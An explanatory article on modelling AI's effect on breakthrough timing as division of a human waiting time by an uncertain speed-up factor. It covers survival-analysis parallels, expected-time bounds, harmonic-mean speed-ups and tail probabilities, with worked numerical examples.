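# Modelling AI acceleration as a random speed-up on the time to a breakthrough

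## What does it mean to divide a waiting time by a random speed-up?

A random speed-up model forecasts when a scientific or technical breakthrough will arrive. It takes the time people would need without AI and divides it by the factor by which AI speeds up the work. Both numbers are uncertain, so the result is a probability distribution over possible dates. Some forecasts of AI progress, such as AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, work this way. That forecast starts with a distribution for how long humans alone would take to get from one AI milestone to the next. The arithmetic would be the same for a vaccine, a fusion reactor or a mathematical proof.

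The model has three quantities. The human time, T_H, is the time from now to the breakthrough if AI gave no help. The speed-up factor, S, is the number by which AI divides the human time. In the basic model S is at least one, which means that AI may turn out to be useless but cannot slow the work down. The accelerated time, T_A, is the wait with AI's help:

T_A = T_H / S

If humans alone would need 20 years and the speed-up S is 2, the wait is 10 years. The model is interesting because nobody knows either number.

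### Putting probabilities on a wait

A random variable is a quantity with an uncertain value, together with the probabilities of the values it might take. T_H, S and T_A are all random variables. Suppose T_H has a median of 20 years, so that if humans work alone, the breakthrough is as likely to come before year 20 as after it. Suppose also that T_H is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a waiting time, which cannot be negative but may be several times the median. On a logarithmic scale, half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, T_H has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 11 and 36 years.

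The distribution function of T_H gives the chance that the breakthrough has come by each date. That chance is 12% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 94% by year 50. The late tail beyond year 50 holds the remaining 6%. The expectation, or mean, is the average of all possible waits, weighted by their probabilities. It is about 23.9 years, almost four years more than the 20-year median, because the small chance of a very long wait raises the mean but not the median.

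Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI makes no difference (S = 1), a 50% chance that it doubles the pace (S = 2) and a 20% chance that it multiplies the pace by five (S = 5). The expectation of S is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.3, although S can never equal 2.3. Suppose also that S and T_H are independent, so learning one would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the other. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real problem or AI system.

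| S | Probability | Median wait with AI's help | Range holding the middle 80% of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 20 years | 9.3 to 43 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 years | 4.6 to 22 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4 years | 1.9 to 8.6 years |

Each row is the same lognormal distribution with its times divided by that row's speed-up. The distribution of T_A is a mixture of the three rows' distributions, weighted by their probabilities.

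### Luck and ignorance

These probabilities reflect both chance in the world and the forecaster's ignorance. Even someone who knew exactly how hard the problem was, and how good every research group was, could not name the month in which someone will stumble on the key idea. The forecaster also doesn't know how hard the problem is or how useful AI is for it, though both have definite values. T_H contains both kinds of uncertainty, while the uncertainty in S, in the example, is almost all ignorance. The 20% is the forecaster's probability that AI works at five times the pace throughout, not the share of days on which it does.

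The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, describes a pilot study that asked forecasters for the probability that progress in the next few years could compress six years of AI advances (those of 2018 to 2024) into two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. A tripled pace is close to a statement about S, but the question left the cause open, so a speed-up from more money or computing power would also count. Both groups were looking at the same world, so the gap between 20% and 8% reflects a difference in belief rather than luck.

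The difference between ignorance and luck matters because evidence can reduce only ignorance. Also, if S is a single unknown number that applies to many problems, the errors in their forecasts are correlated. If AI turns out to be useless, for example, ten breakthroughs forecast with the same S will all tend to come later than expected, and averaging over the ten won't remove that error.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to unknown parameters in a different model, one of an intelligence explosion, where AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Even when all the parameters are known, the random arrival of ideas leaves the date of the explosion uncertain, and this uncertainty does not vanish as a fraction of the time remaining as the date approaches. Not knowing the growth exponent has a different effect. If the exponent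 may be near its critical value, the probability that the explosion has not happened by time t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t only halves it. The average wait is then infinite, even though an explosion is certain for any positive exponent. These are mathematical results, not forecasts of AI development, but they are a good reason to check whether a long tail comes from chance or from not knowing a rate.

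An early model related to the speed-up model also treated its multiplier as a single unknown of this kind. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that let users enter their beliefs about AI timelines as probability distributions. *A9 Math*, a technical note for the application, gives the example of AI that would have arrived in 2060. If smarter scientists fit ten extra years' worth of progress into the period up to 2050, AI arrives in 2050 instead. Part of the speed-up came from a random multiplier on everyone's research ability, which the model drew once "at the beginning of time" rather than each year. Unlike in the speed-up model, the extra ability came from enhancing human intelligence and from embryo selection, not from AI. The multiplier also grew from 1 in 2010 to its full size in 2070, whereas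 S applies in full from the first day.

### A history nobody will see

Once researchers are using AI, we can observe only T_A, not T_H, the time the breakthrough would have taken without AI. T_A alone does not determine both T_H and the speed-up. For example, a breakthrough exactly ten years from now would be consistent with a T_H of 10 years and no speed-up, 20 years and a speed-up of two, or 50 years and a speed-up of five.

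The actual arrival date gives some information about S. In the example, updating on that date with Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of S being 1, 2 or 5 from 30%, 50% and 20% to about 21%, 70% and 9%. A forecaster who knew the date would therefore still assign about a one in five chance that AI had contributed nothing (S = 1).

The counterfactual "no help from AI" is also ambiguous. It might mean research without any AI tools, or research with today's tools and no better ones. The definition of T_H uses the first meaning; under the second, S would measure only the speed-up from further improvements in AI. People who have worked alongside AI for years may also find it hard to say how long anything takes without it. Evidence about T_H therefore has to come from how long comparable problems took before AI or from expert judgement, and neither is much use for a problem unlike any before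 it.

### The accelerated failure time model

Medical statisticians deal with a similar gap between what happened and what would have happened, and they have a model with this structure. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as a death, a relapse or a machine failure to occur. An accelerated failure time model supposes that a treatment or a risk factor makes the whole course of things leading up to the event run faster or slower by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

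log T_A = log T_H − log S

Reeder, Lee and Haneuse (2022), in *Characterizing Quantile-varying Covariate Effects under the Accelerated Failure Time Model*, write the standard model in this log-linear form, with T_H's place taken by a random baseline. They describe the effect as a horizontal stretching or compressing of the survival curve, which shows the chance at each date that the event has not yet happened. The times by which 10%, 50% or 90% of cases have had the event all move by the same factor. (Their "acceleration factor" multiplies the time, so a factor of 1.65 is a delay. S divides the time, and a speed-up of 2 would be an acceleration factor of 0.5.)

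In a medical example, Keiding, Andersen and Klein analysed 205 Danish patients who had had surgery for malignant melanoma, in *The Role of Frailty Models and Accelerated Failure Time Models*. They estimated that, for tumours of equal thickness, ulceration cuts survival time to about 0.47 of what it would otherwise have been. This corresponds to an S of a little over 2, where the waiting time is the time to death rather than to a discovery.

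The textbook model gives the same factor to all patients with the same recorded characteristics. Statisticians have also built models in which the factor varies from case to case, as a random S requires. *Survival Analysis Using a Scale Change Random Effects Model* (Anderson and Louis, 1995) uses an unobserved random effect that changes the time scale. *Baseline and treatment effect heterogeneity for survival times between centers* (Komárek, Lesaffre and Legrand, 2007) lets the effect of a treatment differ between the medical centres in a trial. The same mathematics applies to a breakthrough, but the probabilities then describe a forecaster's uncertainty about one factor rather than actual differences among many patients.

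On the logarithmic scale, dividing by a random speed-up adds noise. When T_H and S are independent, the variances (squared standard deviations) of their logarithms add, so in the example a standard deviation of 0.6 from log T_H and one of 0.56 from log S combine to 0.82 for log T_A. Uncertainty about how much AI helps therefore contributes nearly as much spread as everything else about the problem. These two sources of spread are hard to separate after the fact, even in medicine. Keiding and colleagues, who had data on 205 patients, warn that data with one event per patient have limited power to distinguish randomness within a patient from differences between patients. The problem is harder for a breakthrough, which happens only once.

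### What the factor means causally

Under a causal interpretation, the acceleration factor compares how long a patient lives with the treatment to how long the same patient would have lived without it. Comparing treated people with untreated people may not give this factor, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Estimating S from a list of research projects has the same problem. If researchers use AI mainly on problems that were about to be solved anyway, the AI-assisted projects will finish sooner than the rest even if S is 1. A randomised trial solves this at the level of groups, because its control arm shows how long untreated patients live, but a one-off breakthrough has no control arm.

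Even a perfect trial would not hand over S directly if S varies. Imagine a great many problems like the one in the example, each with its own fixed factor of 1, 2 or 5, and compare the curve of waits without AI to the curve with it:

- The date by which 10% of the breakthroughs have arrived moves from 9.3 years to 3.4, a factor of 2.7.
- The median moves from 20 years to about 10.5, a factor of 1.9.
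- The date by which 90% have arrived moves from 43 years to 29, a factor of only 1.5.

The earliest breakthroughs come mostly from problems that AI sped up fivefold, and the latest mostly from problems that it didn't speed up at all. We can't tell from the two curves alone whether this is happening or whether AI helps every problem equally but helps less as the work goes on.

Reeder and colleagues developed their method for effects that vary along the curve like this. Their motivating example was Alzheimer's disease, where a risk factor might make late-onset cases occur earlier without changing the timing of early-onset ones. An analyst can use such a method to describe how the ratio varies, but needs to know more about the cases to explain why.

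### Compressing time and multiplying the hazard

The most common method in survival analysis assumes that a treatment multiplies the hazard by a constant, rather than scaling time. The hazard is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that the event has not happened yet. Doubling the hazard is the same as halving the waiting time if the hazard is constant over time, but generally not if it changes.

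If a problem needs eight years of preparatory work before anyone has a chance of solving it, the hazard is zero for those eight years. Doubling the hazard leaves it at zero, so a success still cannot come before year eight, whereas halving the waiting time moves the earliest possible success to year four.

More generally, compressing time by a factor of two means that after five calendar years a project is where the human-only project would be after ten, and each further calendar year contains two years of human work. Doubling the hazard instead leaves the project at the five-year stage, with twice the human-only hazard for that stage. The stage matters in the lognormal example because the hazard starts near zero, rises, and eventually falls again, since a problem still unsolved after many decades is probably very hard.

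The basic model divides the waiting time by S, so a forecaster who uses it assumes that AI gets through each step of the work in less time. Multiplying the hazard suits parallel search, where two independent teams look for the same lucky find.

Statisticians like the time scale because estimates on it can depend less on assumptions about unobserved differences between patients. When Keiding and colleagues allowed for such differences in their melanoma data, the estimated effect of ulceration on the logarithm of the hazard rose from 0.97 to 1.70, and it changed again when they assumed a different distribution for those differences. The estimated effects on survival time agreed across the models. This is a good argument for reporting medical results as time ratios, but it is not evidence that AI compresses research time evenly, which depends on how laboratories work.

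### The assumptions

The basic model assumes that T_H and S are independent, so the size of the speed-up does not depend on how hard the problem is. It also assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work by the same factor, starting today, and that this factor stays constant until the breakthrough. Finally, it assumes that S is at least one and that humans would eventually reach the breakthrough without AI, so T_H is finite.

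## When does the expected time fall, and by how much?

If S is at least one, the expected time cannot rise. Take any one way things could turn out, with a human time of t years and a speed-up of s. The wait with AI's help is t/s, and since s is at least one, t/s is no longer than t. T_A is therefore at most T_H in every possible case, and the saving

T_H − T_A = T_H × (1 − 1/S)

is never negative. A quantity that is never negative cannot have a negative average, so E[T_A] ≤ E[T_H]. Soch (2020), in *Monotonicity of the expected value*, proves the general rule in the same way, by averaging the difference between two variables.

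The proof doesn't require the speed-up to be independent of how hard the problem is, so the expected time could not rise even if AI helped only with easy problems or only with hard ones.

E[T_A] is strictly smaller than E[T_H] if E[T_H] is finite, T_H is positive, and S has some chance of exceeding one. AI then has some chance of saving time and never adds any. In the running example, AI saves at least ten years if S is 2 and T_H is at least 20, or if S is 5 and T_H is at least 12.5. The chance of one or the other is about 41%, so the expected saving is at least about 4.1 years. T_H must be positive because a breakthrough that is already here can't come any sooner, and E[T_H] must be finite because an infinite expectation can stay infinite after T_H is divided by S.

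The proof assumes that S is at least one, which means that AI never delays a breakthrough, and only restates that assumption as a claim about averages. It gives no reason to accept the assumption, so it is not evidence that AI will speed up research. A forecaster who thinks AI might slow research down should reject the assumption.

The model's assumptions therefore fix the direction of the change, and only its size is informative. Without some assumption about dependence, the size can vary a lot. In the example, S lies between 1 and 5, so E[T_A] must lie between 4.8 years (a fifth of 23.9) and 23.9 years.

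### The size of the fall under independence

T_A is the product of T_H and 1/S. As the online textbook Statlect warns, there is no easy general formula for the expectation of a product, but for independent variables it is the product of the expectations. If T_H and S are independent, then so are T_H and 1/S, and

E[T_A] = E[T_H] × E[1/S]

In the example, E[1/S] is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.59. AI therefore reduces the expected time from 23.9 years to 23.9 × 0.59, or about 14.1 years, which is a reduction of 9.8 years, or 41%.

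Skipping the middle step and dividing by the average speed-up gives the plug-in estimate, 23.9 / 2.3 = 10.4 years, which is 3.7 years too short. This estimate is always too short because each equal increase in speed saves less time than the one before. Going from S = 1 to S = 2 removes half the human time, while going from 2 to 3 removes only another sixth. A speed-up below the average therefore adds more time than one equally far above the average saves.

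By Jensen's inequality, φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)] for any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. The lecture notes *Important Inequalities* add that the inequality is strict if φ is strictly convex and X is not constant. The function 1/s is strictly convex for positive s, so 1/E[S] is smaller than E[1/S] whenever S is uncertain.

For this function a little algebra also gives the exact size of the gap. Write m for E[S]. For any positive s,

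1/s = 1/m − (s − m)/m² + (s − m)²/(s m²)

Now average over the possible values of S. The middle term disappears, because S is on average equal to m, and what remains is

E[1/S] = 1/m + E[(S − m)²/S] / m²

The last term is the error in the plug-in estimate, as a fraction of E[T_H]. It is like a variance, except that dividing by S gives low speed-ups extra weight. Of the 3.7 years that the plug-in estimate leaves out in the example, about 2.3 come from the possibility that AI makes no difference, 1.3 from the fivefold speed-up and 0.1 from the doubling.

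Uncertainty about S therefore lengthens the expected wait, even when the average of S stays the same. A forecaster who is certain that S is 2.3 should expect to wait 10.4 years, while one who holds the example's beliefs, which have the same average, should expect to wait 14.1 years.

If S has a known maximum, the error in the plug-in estimate is bounded. *Expected value of X and 1/X* (2020) discusses Kantorovich's inequality, which limits E[1/X] for a variable that lies between two positive numbers. For a speed-up between 1 and M, the expected time is at most (1 + M)²/(4M) times the plug-in estimate. The ratio reaches this maximum when S is equally likely to be 1 or M. The maximum is 1.8 for M = 5, compared with an actual ratio of 1.36 in the example, and about 13 for M = 50.

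The plug-in estimate can fail completely if the speed-up S has no maximum. Suppose the probability that S exceeds s is 1/s for every s of at least one. The average speed-up is then infinite, so the plug-in estimate is a wait of zero. But E[1/S] is one half, so the expected time is 12 years. A forecaster who gives even a small probability to very large speed-ups should be especially wary of averaging them.

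### The harmonic-mean speed-up

The uncertain speed-up S gives the same expected time as a fixed speed-up equal to its harmonic mean, 1/E[1/S]. In the example, this is 1/0.59, or about 1.69.

| Average of S | Value | 23.9 years divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, E[S] | 2.30 | 10.4 years |
| Geometric mean (average on the logarithmic scale) | 1.95 | 12.3 years |
| Harmonic mean, 1/E[1/S] | 1.69 | 14.1 years |

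Computer scientists have long argued about the same choice when they sum up a machine's speed on many programs in one number. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, proposes choosing the mean by asking which quantity people care about and how it relates to the one they measured. If the programs run one after another and the total time matters, he recommends the harmonic mean, since time is inversely proportional to speed. If the programs are independent and a given percentage improvement matters equally on each, he recommends the geometric mean. He therefore rejects a 2024 proposal to use the harmonic mean for benchmark suites, because nobody runs their programs one after another.

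By that test, the harmonic mean is the right average for the expected time. The expected time is a sum of years weighted by the probability of each branch, and a year counts the same in every branch. In Nematallah's example, making one of two equally long programs ten times faster shortens the total as much as making both about 1.8 times faster. Similarly, an even chance of no speed-up or a tenfold speed-up gives the same expected time as a guaranteed speed-up of about 1.8, well below the arithmetic mean of 5.5.

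Dividing T_H by the arithmetic mean would be correct if AI's usefulness fluctuated from week to week and the example's 30%, 50% and 20% were shares of time rather than probabilities. Each calendar year would then contain about 2.3 years of human work, so a project long enough to average out the fluctuations would take about T_H/2.3. In the basic model, the speed-up is constant within each branch, so the no-help branch has no faster weeks to offset the slow ones.

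Measured AI speed-ups vary enough for this to matter. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to make 32 scientific programs run faster. They counted a submission as a speed-up of 1 if it gave wrong results or ran no faster than the original. Their main score is the average share of running time saved, which is 1 − E[1/S] if we treat the 32 tasks as equally likely branches.

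On an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saved 40.3% of the running time, a harmonic-mean speed-up of 1.675. The savings on individual tasks imply an arithmetic mean speed-up of about 3.6. Two of the 32 tasks, with speed-ups of roughly 33 and 17, account for more than 40% of the sum used to calculate that mean. A speed-up of 3.6 would leave 28% of the running time, but about 60% remained. These are running times of programs, so they don't measure S for a scientific breakthrough, but they are a real example of a few large speed-ups making an average misleading.

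### The floor set by the no-help branch

The expected time in the example is the sum of three contributions, one from each branch:

0.3 × 23.94 + 0.5 × 23.94/2 + 0.2 × 23.94/5 = 7.18 + 5.99 + 0.96 = 14.13 years

The first contribution does not depend on how large the speed-ups in the other branches are. Since the other contributions cannot be negative, independence gives a floor:

E[T_A] ≥ P(S = 1) × E[T_H]

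In the example, even if AI solved the problem instantly whenever it helped, the expected time would still be 7.2 years, about half of the original 14.1. The harmonic-mean speed-up therefore cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, while the chance of no help stays at 30%. If the fivefold speed-up became fiftyfold, the expected time would fall only to 13.3 years. The average speed-up would rise to 11.3, however, so the plug-in estimate would drop to 2.1 years, far below the 7.2-year floor.

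Nematallah derives a similar limit for benchmark scores. If one of ten equally weighted values grows without bound, the harmonic mean rises by at most 11%.

Making AI somewhat useful where it would have been useless can reduce the expected time more than making it far more useful where it already works well. Moving ten percentage points of probability from no help to a doubled pace would save 1.2 years, while making the fivefold speed-up infinite would save just under one year.

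Results from *Accelerate Bench* illustrate how tasks with no speed-up reduce the average time saved. On the newer version of the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher geometric mean speed-up than Claude Sonnet 5.5, 3.94 against 3.83. But it saved less running time, 59.4% against 67.4%, so its harmonic mean speed-up was about 2.5 against Sonnet's 3.1. Sonnet made every program at least 1.25 times faster, while Opus did so on 84% of the tasks. Three Opus runs counted as failures because the provider's safety classifiers had stopped them. Liu and colleagues report that Opus saved 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

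One might object that nobody believes AI's help would be exactly zero. The floor survives this with a small change. If S is at most s with some probability, then

E[T_A] ≥ P(S ≤ s) × E[T_H] / s

If there is a 30% chance that AI speeds the work up by no more than a tenth, the expected time is at least 6.5 years. In the example, S is at most 2 with probability 80%, so the expected time is at least 9.6 years.

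The floor applies only to the expected time, and the breakthrough may well come in three years. The floor also reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about whether AI helps, so it changes with the evidence. If the forecaster learned that AI does help, and scaled up the other two probabilities to sum to 1, the expected time would fall to 9.9 years. Learning that AI does not help would raise it to 23.9 years. The formula also assumes that the speed-up is independent of how long the breakthrough would take without AI. If AI is useless mainly on problems that would have been solved quickly anyway, the no-help case adds less to the expected time.

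### When the expectation is infinite

So far E[T_H] has been finite. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that humans would never reach the breakthrough, and that otherwise T_H follows the lognormal distribution of the example. Then E[T_H] is infinite, because the average gives 20% weight to an infinite wait. Dividing an infinite wait by two or five leaves it infinite, so E[T_A] is infinite too, even if AI saves decades in the other 80% of cases. The inequality E[T_A] ≤ E[T_H] still holds, but it is uninformative because both sides are infinite.

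Koby Lewis raises this problem in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Any chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) never arrives, for example because of an earlier catastrophe or an indefinite ban, makes the expected arrival time infinite or undefined. Lewis suggests that people who give a timeline as a single number could mean the average over the cases where AGI does arrive, the median, or another percentile. He guesses that most mean the median, which is what forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold use. A commenter suggests a third reading, the mode, or single most likely date, and notes that it tends to make timelines look shorter. For T_H in the original example, the mode is 14 years, the median 20 and the mean 23.9.

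Quantiles, the dates by which the breakthrough has come with a given probability, can stay finite even when there is a chance of "never". Acceleration cannot raise any quantile, because T_A is at most T_H in every case. With the 20% chance of "never", the median falls from 24.2 years for the human time to 13.7 for the accelerated time. The median becomes infinite only if the chance of "never" reaches one half, and even then the 10% or 25% date may be finite. Which quantile to quote depends on its use. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post that calls for a treaty against superintelligent AI, argues that the 10% date should be the headline and the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. That makes sense for someone who has to be ready in time, but it would badly mislead a reader who took the 10% date for a central forecast.

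The mean conditional on arrival is also finite here. It falls from 23.9 years to 14.1, as in the original example, because dividing by S doesn't change which cases arrive and, under independence, the ratio of the averages stays the same. But this measure can mislead outside the basic model. Suppose AI also produced breakthroughs in the cases where humans would never have succeeded, each after 100 years. No case would be worse than before, and a fifth would be far better. Yet the mean conditional on arrival would rise to 0.8 × 14.1 + 0.2 × 100, about 31 years, because the average would now include late successes it previously excluded. Comparing conditional means is safe only if both cover the same cases, or if the forecaster reports the probability of arrival beside each.

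The expected time can also be infinite when the breakthrough is certain to come, as with the uncertain growth exponent in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The median and the probabilities of long waits are still usable. In that paper's illustrative calculation, limited to the cases in which an intelligence explosion happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten.

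To see what a speed-up does to such a tail, suppose the chance that T_H exceeds t years is 10/t, for t of at least ten. The median is 20 years, as in the running example, but the mean is infinite. If S has the usual three values and is independent of T_H, the chance that T_A exceeds t is

0.3 × 10/t + 0.5 × 10/(2t) + 0.2 × 10/(5t) = 5.9/t

for t of at least ten. The median falls from 20 years to 11.8, and the chance of waiting more than a century falls from 10% to 5.9%. Both shrink by the harmonic-mean speed-up of 1.69, so E[1/S] remains informative even though multiplying it by E[T_H] no longer is. This neat agreement depends on the 1/t tail, and for the lognormal the median fell by a factor of 1.9.

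If T_H has an infinite mean, dependence between S and T_H could still make the mean of T_A finite. If S grew in proportion to T_H on the longest problems, T_A would stay bounded however long humans alone would have needed. A speed-up with a fixed maximum can't do this, because T_A is then at least T_H divided by that maximum, which also has an infinite mean.

A forecaster who still wants an average in years can cap each wait at some horizon and take the mean, which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time. If every wait of more than 100 years counts as exactly 100, the average in the heavy-tailed example falls from 33.0 years to 21.9. This average depends on the horizon, but it is always finite, and it includes a breakthrough that never comes as a wait of 100 years.

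## How much likelier does a very early or very late breakthrough become?

Two forecasts with the same expected time can disagree badly about the chance of a breakthrough within three years. In the basic model, AI cannot lower that chance, and the same goes for any other date. Since T_A is T_H divided by S, the breakthrough comes by date t exactly when T_H ≤ tS. S is at least one, so whenever humans alone would have met the date, humans with AI meet it too. AI also adds the cases in which humans alone would have been late, but by a factor of no more than S:

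P(T_A ≤ t) = P(T_H ≤ t) + P(t < T_H ≤ tS)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(T_A ≤ t) ≥ P(T_H ≤ t) for every t. Probabilists call this stochastic dominance. Like the result for the expected time, it requires S to be at least one but does not require independence.

The chance of arrival by date t rises strictly if the last term is positive. In the running example it is positive at every date, because a lognormal T_H has some chance of falling in any interval. This need not hold in general. Suppose a problem will take humans less than five years if the current approach works and more than a century if it doesn't. A fivefold speed-up then leaves the chance of success by year 10 unchanged, because T_H cannot fall between 10 and 50 years.

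Stochastic dominance is more informative than a comparison of averages. AI does not raise the expected value of any harm that grows with the wait, such as the number of patients who die before a treatment exists, and it does not lower the expected value of a harm that shrinks with the wait, such as the damage from meeting a dangerous technology unprepared. People who disagree about how steeply these harms change over time can still agree on the direction of AI's effect.

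### The early-arrival probability

Suppose that S and T_H are independent. If the speed-up turns out to be s, the chance of arrival by date t is the chance that T_H is at most ts, which is F_H(ts), where F_H is the distribution function of T_H. Averaging over the possible speed-ups gives

P(T_A ≤ t) = E[F_H(tS)]

For year 3 in the example, this is

0.3 × F_H(3) + 0.5 × F_H(6) + 0.2 × F_H(15) = 0.02% + 1.12% + 6.32% = 7.5%

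The plug-in estimate treats S as if it were certain to be 2.3, so it gives F_H(2.3t) instead.

| | Humans alone | With AI | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived within 3 years | 0.08% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Arrived within 5 years | 1.0% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Arrived within 10 years | 12% | 47% | 59% |
| Arrived within 20 years | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| Still waiting after 40 years | 12% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

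AI raises the chance of a breakthrough by around year 12 from 20% to 56%, the largest increase in percentage points at any date. The relative increase is far larger at early dates, with a breakthrough about four times as likely within ten years and about 95 times as likely within three.

Most of the 7.5% comes from the fivefold speed-up. If the breakthrough arrives within three years, there is an 85% chance that S was 5. If it still hasn't arrived after 40 years, there is an 88% chance that AI made no difference. Forecasts for the next few years therefore depend mostly on how likely very large speed-ups are, and forecasts of long delays depend mostly on how likely AI is to help at all.

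The expected time to a breakthrough and the chance of an early one are sensitive to different changes in belief. Moving ten percentage points of probability from AI giving no help to AI doubling the pace reduces the expected time more than making the fivefold speed-up infinite does. But that move adds just 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a breakthrough within three years, while making the speed-up infinite raises that chance from 7.5% to 21%. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about the expected time and still differ by a factor of about three on the chance of a breakthrough that soon.

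In the formula, the chance of a breakthrough by year 3 depends mainly on F_H(15), the chance that humans alone would succeed within 15 years. Forecasters have more evidence about F_H(15) than about F_H(3), which is tiny and depends heavily on the choice of a lognormal distribution.

### Why the plug-in estimate misses both tails

The plug-in estimate is too low for the chance of a breakthrough by year 3, too high for the chance of one by year 10, and too low for the chance of waiting more than 40 years. This is because F_H is S-shaped, convex up to the mode of T_H (about 14 years in the example) and concave after that.

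If t is less than 2.8 years, then t, 2t and 5t all lie in the convex part of F_H. By Jensen's inequality, the average of F_H over these three points is larger than F_H at their average, so the plug-in estimate understates the chance of an early breakthrough. If t is more than 14 years, all three points lie in the concave part and the inequality reverses. The plug-in estimate then overstates the chance that the breakthrough has happened by t, and so understates the chance that it comes later.

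Between 2.8 and 14 years the three points lie on both sides of the mode, and convexity alone does not settle the sign. A second-order approximation gives a rough guide:

E[F_H(tS)] − F_H(t × E[S]) ≈ ½ t² × Var(S) × F_H″(t × E[S])

The right-hand side changes sign where 2.3t equals the mode, at about 6.1 years. The two methods actually cross at about 5.6 years, when both give a 23% chance of arrival. Uncertainty about S therefore moves probability from the middle dates towards both extremes.

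Dividing every human time by the harmonic-mean speed-up of 1.69 gives the right expected time but understates the chance of a very early or very late breakthrough. It gives a 1.1% chance of arrival within three years, compared with 7.5% in the model, and a 2.1% chance of waiting more than 40 years, compared with 4.2%. A fixed speed-up would have to be about 2.8 to match the model's three-year probability and about 1.4 to match its 40-year probability, so a forecaster who wants probabilities for several dates needs the whole distribution of S.

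The early half of this result depends on F_H being convex at first. Suppose instead that the hazard is constant, so that an unsolved problem is equally likely to be solved on any given day. F_H is then concave everywhere, and uncertainty about S makes early arrival slightly less likely than the plug-in estimate. With the same 20-year median, the chance of arrival within three years is 20.5%, compared with a plug-in estimate of 21.3%. The late tail is still fatter, with a 10.6% chance of waiting more than 40 years, compared with 4.1%.

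A constant hazard fits a problem that a single lucky discovery could solve. Most research needs several things to go right in sequence, so very early success is rare and F_H is convex near zero.

### Steps in sequence and the far early tail

Suppose a breakthrough requires k steps in order, and each has a small, constant chance per year of succeeding once the one before it is done. Call these yearly rates λ₁ to λ_k. For a short time t, the chance of completing all of them is approximately

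F_H(t) ≈ (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_k) × t^k / k!

Each step contributes a factor of λt, and the division by k! reflects the required order. If AI doubles the pace of every step, it doubles each of the k factors, so the chance rises by 2^k. For an uncertain speed-up,

P(T_A ≤ t) ≈ E[S^k] × F_H(t)

This holds for any human time whose distribution function behaves like c × t^k near zero, provided that very large speed-ups are rare enough. In the example, E[S] is 2.3, so AI makes very early success 2.3 times as likely when only one step is needed. For three steps the multiple is

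0.3 × 1³ + 0.5 × 2³ + 0.2 × 5³ = 29.3

and the fivefold speed-up contributes 25 of the 29.3. The plug-in estimate gives 2.3³, or about 12.2, which is less than half the correct figure. With one step the two agree, which is why they came out so close under a constant hazard.

The same power law appears in work on the history of life. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) considers evolutionary steps so hard that most planets never complete them, and derives a chance of completing n steps by time t that is proportional to t^n. Requiring the steps to come in a fixed order changes only the constant. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) gives cancer as a case that researchers can check. A cell must collect several rare mutations to become cancerous, and the timing of cancers follows the power law, which researchers sometimes use to infer the number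 of hard mutation steps. They can fit the curve to many cancers, but someone forecasting a single breakthrough has to guess the number of steps from the structure of the problem.

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* also gives the average arrival time for the rare cases that finish within a fixed window. With n hard steps, that average is n/(n + 1) of the way through the window, so for three steps and a two-year window it is a year and a half. AI doesn't change this fraction while the power law holds, because it multiplies the chances for all very early dates by the same factor, E[S^k].

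The multiple of 29.3 holds only in the limit of very short times. For three equally hard steps with a total median of 20 years, AI makes success within a month about 28 times as likely, within a year 21 times, and within three years 11 times (9.1% rather than 0.8%). With a fivefold speed-up, the first three years contain 15 years of human work, and the power law no longer holds over a period that long.

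The width of the distribution of S matters more when a breakthrough needs more steps. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speed-up in software progress from automating AI research at between 2 and 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. If S is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, its average is about 10.8, and the cube of that average is about 1,270. The average of S cubed is about 3,900, and speed-ups above 16 account for seven eighths of that. A breakthrough that needs three steps in sequence becomes about 3,900 times more likely, but only over periods so short that even 32 times the period is brief compared with the time each step takes. Over longer periods, that figure greatly overstates the effect.

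### Shortcuts, delays and very thin tails

Real problems may have more than one route to a solution. Lawley (2020), in *Extreme first passage times for random walks on networks*, studied searchers that jump at random between the nodes of a network until they reach a target. He proved that a searcher's chance of reaching the target within a short time t is approximately Λt^d/d!, where d is the smallest number of jumps needed to reach it. Λ is the product of the jump rates along each route of that length, summed over all such routes. Longer routes make almost no difference when t is short enough.

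Suppose a problem can be solved either by three ordinary steps, each with a rate of 5% per year, or by a single leap with a rate of 0.05% per year. The leap is about 25 times as likely as the three steps to succeed within the first year. With the speed-ups in the example, AI makes the three steps about 26 times as likely to succeed in that year, but the leap only 2.3 times as likely. The overall chance of success roughly triples, from 0.05% to 0.17%. An unlikely shortcut therefore makes a very early breakthrough more likely, but reduces the factor by which AI raises that chance.

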